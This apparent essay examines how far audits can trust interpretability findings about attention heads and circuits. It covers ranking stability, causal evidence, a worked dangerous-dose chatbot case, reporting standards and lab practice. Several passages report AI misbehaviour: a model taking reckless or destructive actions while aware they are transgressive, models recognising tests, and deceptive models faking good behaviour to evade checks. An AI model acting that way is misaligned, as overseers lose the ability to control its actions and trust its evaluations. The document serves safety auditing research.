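Removing the units a search selects can have a stable effect even when the list of units is unstable. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 60% of certain prompts, eight heads contribute equally to this behaviour, and removing any six of them lowers the rate to 5%. Two searches that each pick six of the eight heads may share only four, giving a Jaccard index of 0.5, well below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggest for a stable circuit. Removing either set still has the same effect. The instability therefore undermines an audit's claim that six particular heads are the ones responsible, but not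 its claim that removing them nearly stops the behaviour.

### What each claim needs

Audit claims about units differ in how much stability they need, and only some of them depend on the order of a ranking.

| Claim | What has to be stable | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| This unit contributes | The direction and rough size of its effect | Its exact rank |
| These are the units responsible | Which units are in the set | Their order within the set |
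| Nothing else does this | The failure of repeated searches for alternatives | The order of the known units |
| Disabling these removes the behaviour | The joint effect on new prompts | Which of several equivalent sets the search finds |
| The next version works the same way | The effect in the new model | The numbering of the units |

The claim that a unit contributes is the easiest to support. The auditor ablates the unit on many prompts and reports the average effect with its uncertainty. These prompts should be different from the ones used to rank the units, because the largest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the true effect. If 1,000 heads had no effect and each score had normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score would typically be about 3.2 points, but the same head would score zero on average on new prompts.

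Low overlap between circuits does the most damage when an audit must name the units responsible, because that requires a stable set. The auditor can rerun the whole search on resampled data and report how often each unit appears. A certificate like the one Certified Circuits provides would also help, although it covers only small changes to the dataset.

A ranking from single ablations cannot rule out that other units also produce the behaviour, because redundant units may score close to zero. Conditional co-ablation can reveal some of these units, but only if the auditor already knows the main set. Finding one would refute the claim that no other units produce the behaviour, but each search that finds none supports the claim only a little.

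A claim about disabling units is easier to test because it concerns the model's behaviour. Suppose the altered model gives no harmful answers on 300 new, independently chosen prompts. With 95% confidence, its true rate of harmful answers on prompts of that kind is below about 1%, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one. That still allows up to about 10,000 harmful answers per million prompts, and the limit doesn't apply to prompts designed to bring the behaviour back.

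Whether a finding carries over to a model's next version depends on how the developer made that version. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so each head keeps its number and may keep its function. If the developer instead trains from new random weights, the same number no longer identifies a corresponding head. The auditor has to repeat the test in both cases. Yao and colleagues found that the most important heads can change even within a single training run, while the model continues to perform well.

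### Matching words to causal evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, offer a more formal way to match a claim to its evidence. They use the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates three kinds of question. Their example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests:

- An associational question asks whether some pattern of activations predicts refusal.
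- An interventional question asks whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses.
- A counterfactual question asks whether, on a particular prompt that the model wrongly answered, a different activation would have made it refuse.

Evidence at one rung of the causal ladder does not support a claim at a higher rung. Ablation is an intervention, so it can show that changing a set of heads changes the average refusal rate on the tested prompts, but not that those heads are the only refusal mechanism, because other heads might have a similar effect. Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a separate problem of identification, which more ablations of the same heads would not solve.

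An experimenter can measure the exact effect of replacing one attention head's output on one prompt by rerunning the network, so calling counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision seems too strict for simple cases. It is harder to decide which replacement to use and what else to hold fixed, and an audit has to decide both.

The paper also includes a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% used language that could suggest stronger causal evidence than the method provided. This share averaged 64% for papers on circuit discovery and 35% for applied papers. Papers commonly described the result of an intervention as "the circuit".

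These percentages are rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main classifications under human oversight, and when seven models repeated the task from fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The study also scored hedged statements such as "may encode" as unhedged. The word "encodes" is on the highest rung in the models' instructions but on the lowest in the paper's own checklist. Joshi and colleagues say the result concerns the field's vocabulary and does not show that the findings are unreliable.

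The checklist is useful despite this problem. Researchers use it to state the exact quantity they measured, the rungs of their method and their claim, and the alternatives they have not ruled out. They also list which prompts, seeds and ablation methods they varied, and state where the claim stops applying. An auditor who filled it in honestly would find it hard to turn an average effect on one set of prompts into a general statement about the model.

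### A worked case

Suppose a medical chatbot sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller, and an audit claims that four named attention heads cause this answer. On 500 prompts about the drug, the model recommends a dangerous dose 40% of the time. When the auditor replaces the four heads' outputs with their means, the rate falls to 5%. (These figures are invented.)

Before running any more checks, the auditor should decide on the model version, the definition of a dangerous answer and the replacement value, and not change them afterwards. Otherwise it would be easy to adjust them until the result looked good. The following checks would help determine what the four heads do.

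| Check | Result that supports the claim | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the ablation on new prompts | The rate falls to about 5% again | The rate falls only to 30% |
| Ablate many random sets of four heads in the same layers | The rate stays near 40% | Many sets also lower it to about 5% |
| Ask ordinary medical questions during the ablation | The answers stay correct | The model becomes confused about everything |
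| Use resampled values instead of means | The rate falls by a similar amount | The rate hardly changes |
| Copy the four heads' outputs from prompts that get dangerous answers into matched prompts that get safe ones | Dangerous answers appear | The answers stay safe |
| Search for other sets of heads | No separate set has a similar effect | Four different heads also lower the rate to 5% |

The audit's claim would not hold as stated if it failed on new prompts or if ablating random heads caused a similar drop. In the second case, the four named heads would have no special connection to the dangerous answer. The auditor needs to test many random sets of heads, since Xu's experiments with Pythia 1B showed how misleading a single set can be.

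The test on ordinary questions rules out the possibility that the ablation just damaged the model in general. A badly damaged model may stop recommending dangerous doses because it no longer gives usable advice, which wouldn't show that the four heads had any particular role in producing the harmful answer.

If copying the heads' outputs does not produce dangerous answers, the heads may still be necessary, because their signal might work only together with signals from other heads. Auditors could then report that the dangerous answer depends on these heads in the tested conditions, but not that the heads are enough to produce it.

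Finding another set whose disabling stops the behaviour would count against calling the four heads the only cause, but it would still be true that disabling those four nearly stops the behaviour. The second set might not be a backup, because the two sets could be successive steps in one process, and disabling either would then stop it. If each set could produce the behaviour without the other, disabling only one would do little.

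Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a real case with a similar claim. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their questions, each with two possible answers. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. The researchers found that interactions between features related to detecting harm and features related to refusal reduced the model's attention to the correct answer.

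Goel and colleagues identified one refusal feature as responsible for the effect. Pushing the model's activations away from that feature raised accuracy to 93% and restored 58 of the 67 lost answers. This is good evidence that changing one feature can reverse most of the behaviour on these questions, but showing that no other feature could do the same would require searching for others. They ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting, so an audit would need to repeat it on new questions before relying on it.

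### Proposals for auditing standards

The simplest proposal is to report stability with every circuit. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap between circuits found on resampled data, along with the variation in their error rates. They also want researchers to vary the strength of the intervention and to disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular search settings.

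One experiment on GPT-2 small added random noise to the token vectors at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of about 0.2. An auditor who tested only that amplitude could get an unusually unstable result, and one who skipped it could miss the problem. Testing and reporting the whole range takes more compute, but it shows whether a finding depends on one convenient setting.

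Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would keep reviewing published work and post replications, criticisms, negative results and unfinished experiments. Users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and debate them on open pages. Other tools would trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and warn readers if any of these turned out to be false.

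Their main example is a disagreement about small networks that learn group operations, which generalize operations such as addition. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how the networks worked, and in 2024, Stander and colleagues gave a conflicting explanation. Both papers passed peer review. In 2025, a different group, Wilson Wu and colleagues, concluded that both explanations were partly right but that differences in method had made them hard to compare.

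This example supports the case for reviewing work after publication. It is weaker evidence about importance rankings, because the dispute was about the algorithm rather than the order of the units. Ordinary research also resolved the dispute within about two years, which may be fast enough for science but too slow for a company that plans to release a model next month.

Lan and colleagues also describe an imaginary audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks in short patient descriptions. The auditors reproduce the original results and find nothing wrong with the prompts or the code, but they notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent", several supposedly important components have almost no effect or a negative one, so they reject the causal claim.

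This can happen for the same reason it does with a head that promotes both names equally on IOI. Suppose restoring one component raises the probability of each label from 20% to 40% and lowers the probability of unrelated words. The logit difference is zero before and after the restoration.

Probability is sometimes a better measure than the logit difference. If the hospital's software sends an alert whenever the probability of "urgent" exceeds 30%, the component matters a great deal, because restoring it triggers the alert. The audit should use the measure that matches how the hospital uses the model.

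Lan and colleagues built a simple demonstration tool that uses a language model to check a written circuit explanation against ten criteria. A toy explanation of the IOI circuit met eight, including causal tests and robustness on new data. The two it missed were reporting results from several seeds and examining how the search broke ties. The tool can find missing evidence quickly, but it checks the write-up and does not rerun the experiments, so a faulty script could still pass if it were described confidently.

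Lan and colleagues discuss objections to common standards, including that formal rules could discourage original work and that methods may change too quickly for any rule to last. They reply that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that passing a checklist should never count as proof. They point to MIAME, a reporting standard in biology that lists the information researchers must provide about certain gene experiments.

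MIAME is a persuasive precedent for routine stability reporting, since in both cases researchers record facts that others need. It is less informative about whether an open platform would work. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their platform depends on active users and has none yet. Researchers also get more credit for new papers than for checking old ones, and it is uncertain whether public reviewer profiles would change that.

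### One layer among several

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs to meet such a high standard on its own. Neel Nanda argues for treating it as one of several imperfect layers of defence. The usual case for relying on it is that a deceptive model could fake good behaviour more easily than it could fake its internal processes. Nanda used to find this convincing but now thinks people who argue this way hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which also has serious problems. Interpretability tools miss things, researchers have no known correct answers to check the results against, and proving that a model contains no deceptive mechanism is very hard.

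An imperfect check can still help if it catches models that the other checks miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 50%. If their errors are independent, only 10% of dangerous models get past both. If the internal check misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, adding it leaves the miss rate at 20%.

The internal check must also flag dangerous models at a higher rate than safe ones. If it flags half of each, it is no better than a coin toss. An importance ranking that changes completely on new data may be equally uninformative, in which case including it in an audit would create extra work and false confidence. Nanda's argument therefore allows for modestly reliable evidence but does not justify using evidence that is mostly noise. It works best when interpretability provides a possible explanation for strange behaviour that another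 method can test.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made a similar shift, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress with experiments. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test but fail elsewhere. This is a fair standard for an audit, although a method can be useful for exploration long before it meets that standard.

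Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are much more pessimistic. In the essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, and that starting from individual parts is the wrong approach. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out most of the unusual cases, where dangerous behaviour often occurs.

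Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a disappointing record. In one study, DeepMind researchers spent months finding components that helped the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model do a particular task, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. SAEs later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to monitor and change a model's behaviour.

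The point about unusual cases is a strong reason to distrust claims that nothing else in a model can cause some harm. It is a weaker objection to a narrow claim, such as that disabling four heads makes one harmful answer less likely on a defined set of prompts. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that studying individual components reveals little, because models often keep working after losing entire layers. But redundancy and self-repair can keep a model working even when the missing components normally do important work.

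Their alternative also has stability problems. Joshi and colleagues note that a direction in a model's activations may reliably change behaviour but still mix several concepts, and that another direction might work equally well. An auditor who replaced a list of heads with such a direction would still have to test it on new prompts and look for other directions that work equally well.

### Current practice and rules

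Anthropic has recently used interpretability in audits without depending on a ranking of units. The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model and its safety tests, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. This claim concerns what the model represents while it acts, not which heads or neurons produce the action. "Aware" could describe anything from a pattern that accompanies the actions to a signal that influences them, so the strength of the claim depends on which of these the analyses tested.

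Another method translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They used the method in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

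The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. Nanda recommends a similar approach, using one method to form hypotheses about what may be happening and others to test them.

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities accordingly. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on breaking models into understandable components. It now gives more attention to detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and to finding the causes of particular incidents. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so relying on what they write is less safe.

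Importance rankings may still help investigate an incident, because the investigation concerns one model and one kind of action. They are less suited to the broad conclusions a company needs before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. A list of important heads can't establish either claim, because both are claims that something is absent.

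The report bases its claim about misalignment on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an examination of the actual training process and an alignment assessment. It describes each of these as making hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but draws a stronger conclusion from them together. That stronger conclusion depends on the lines of evidence not failing for the same reason. A model that recognises tests, for example, could weaken several of them at once.

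The regulations and guidance that Lan and colleagues review do not call for evidence about individual units either. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires certain systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but Lan and colleagues note that the Act leaves the required level of transparency unclear. Draft 2025 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration calls for clear information about medical AI but acknowledges that explanations of its predictions are often limited.

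The most specific demand in their review comes from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which told lenders in 2023 that if they refuse credit because of someone's spending, they must identify the particular behaviour that led to the refusal. A circuit could help show how the model used that information, but an auditor can test its effect more directly by changing the relevant entry in the applicant's spending record, leaving the network unchanged, and seeing whether the decision changes.
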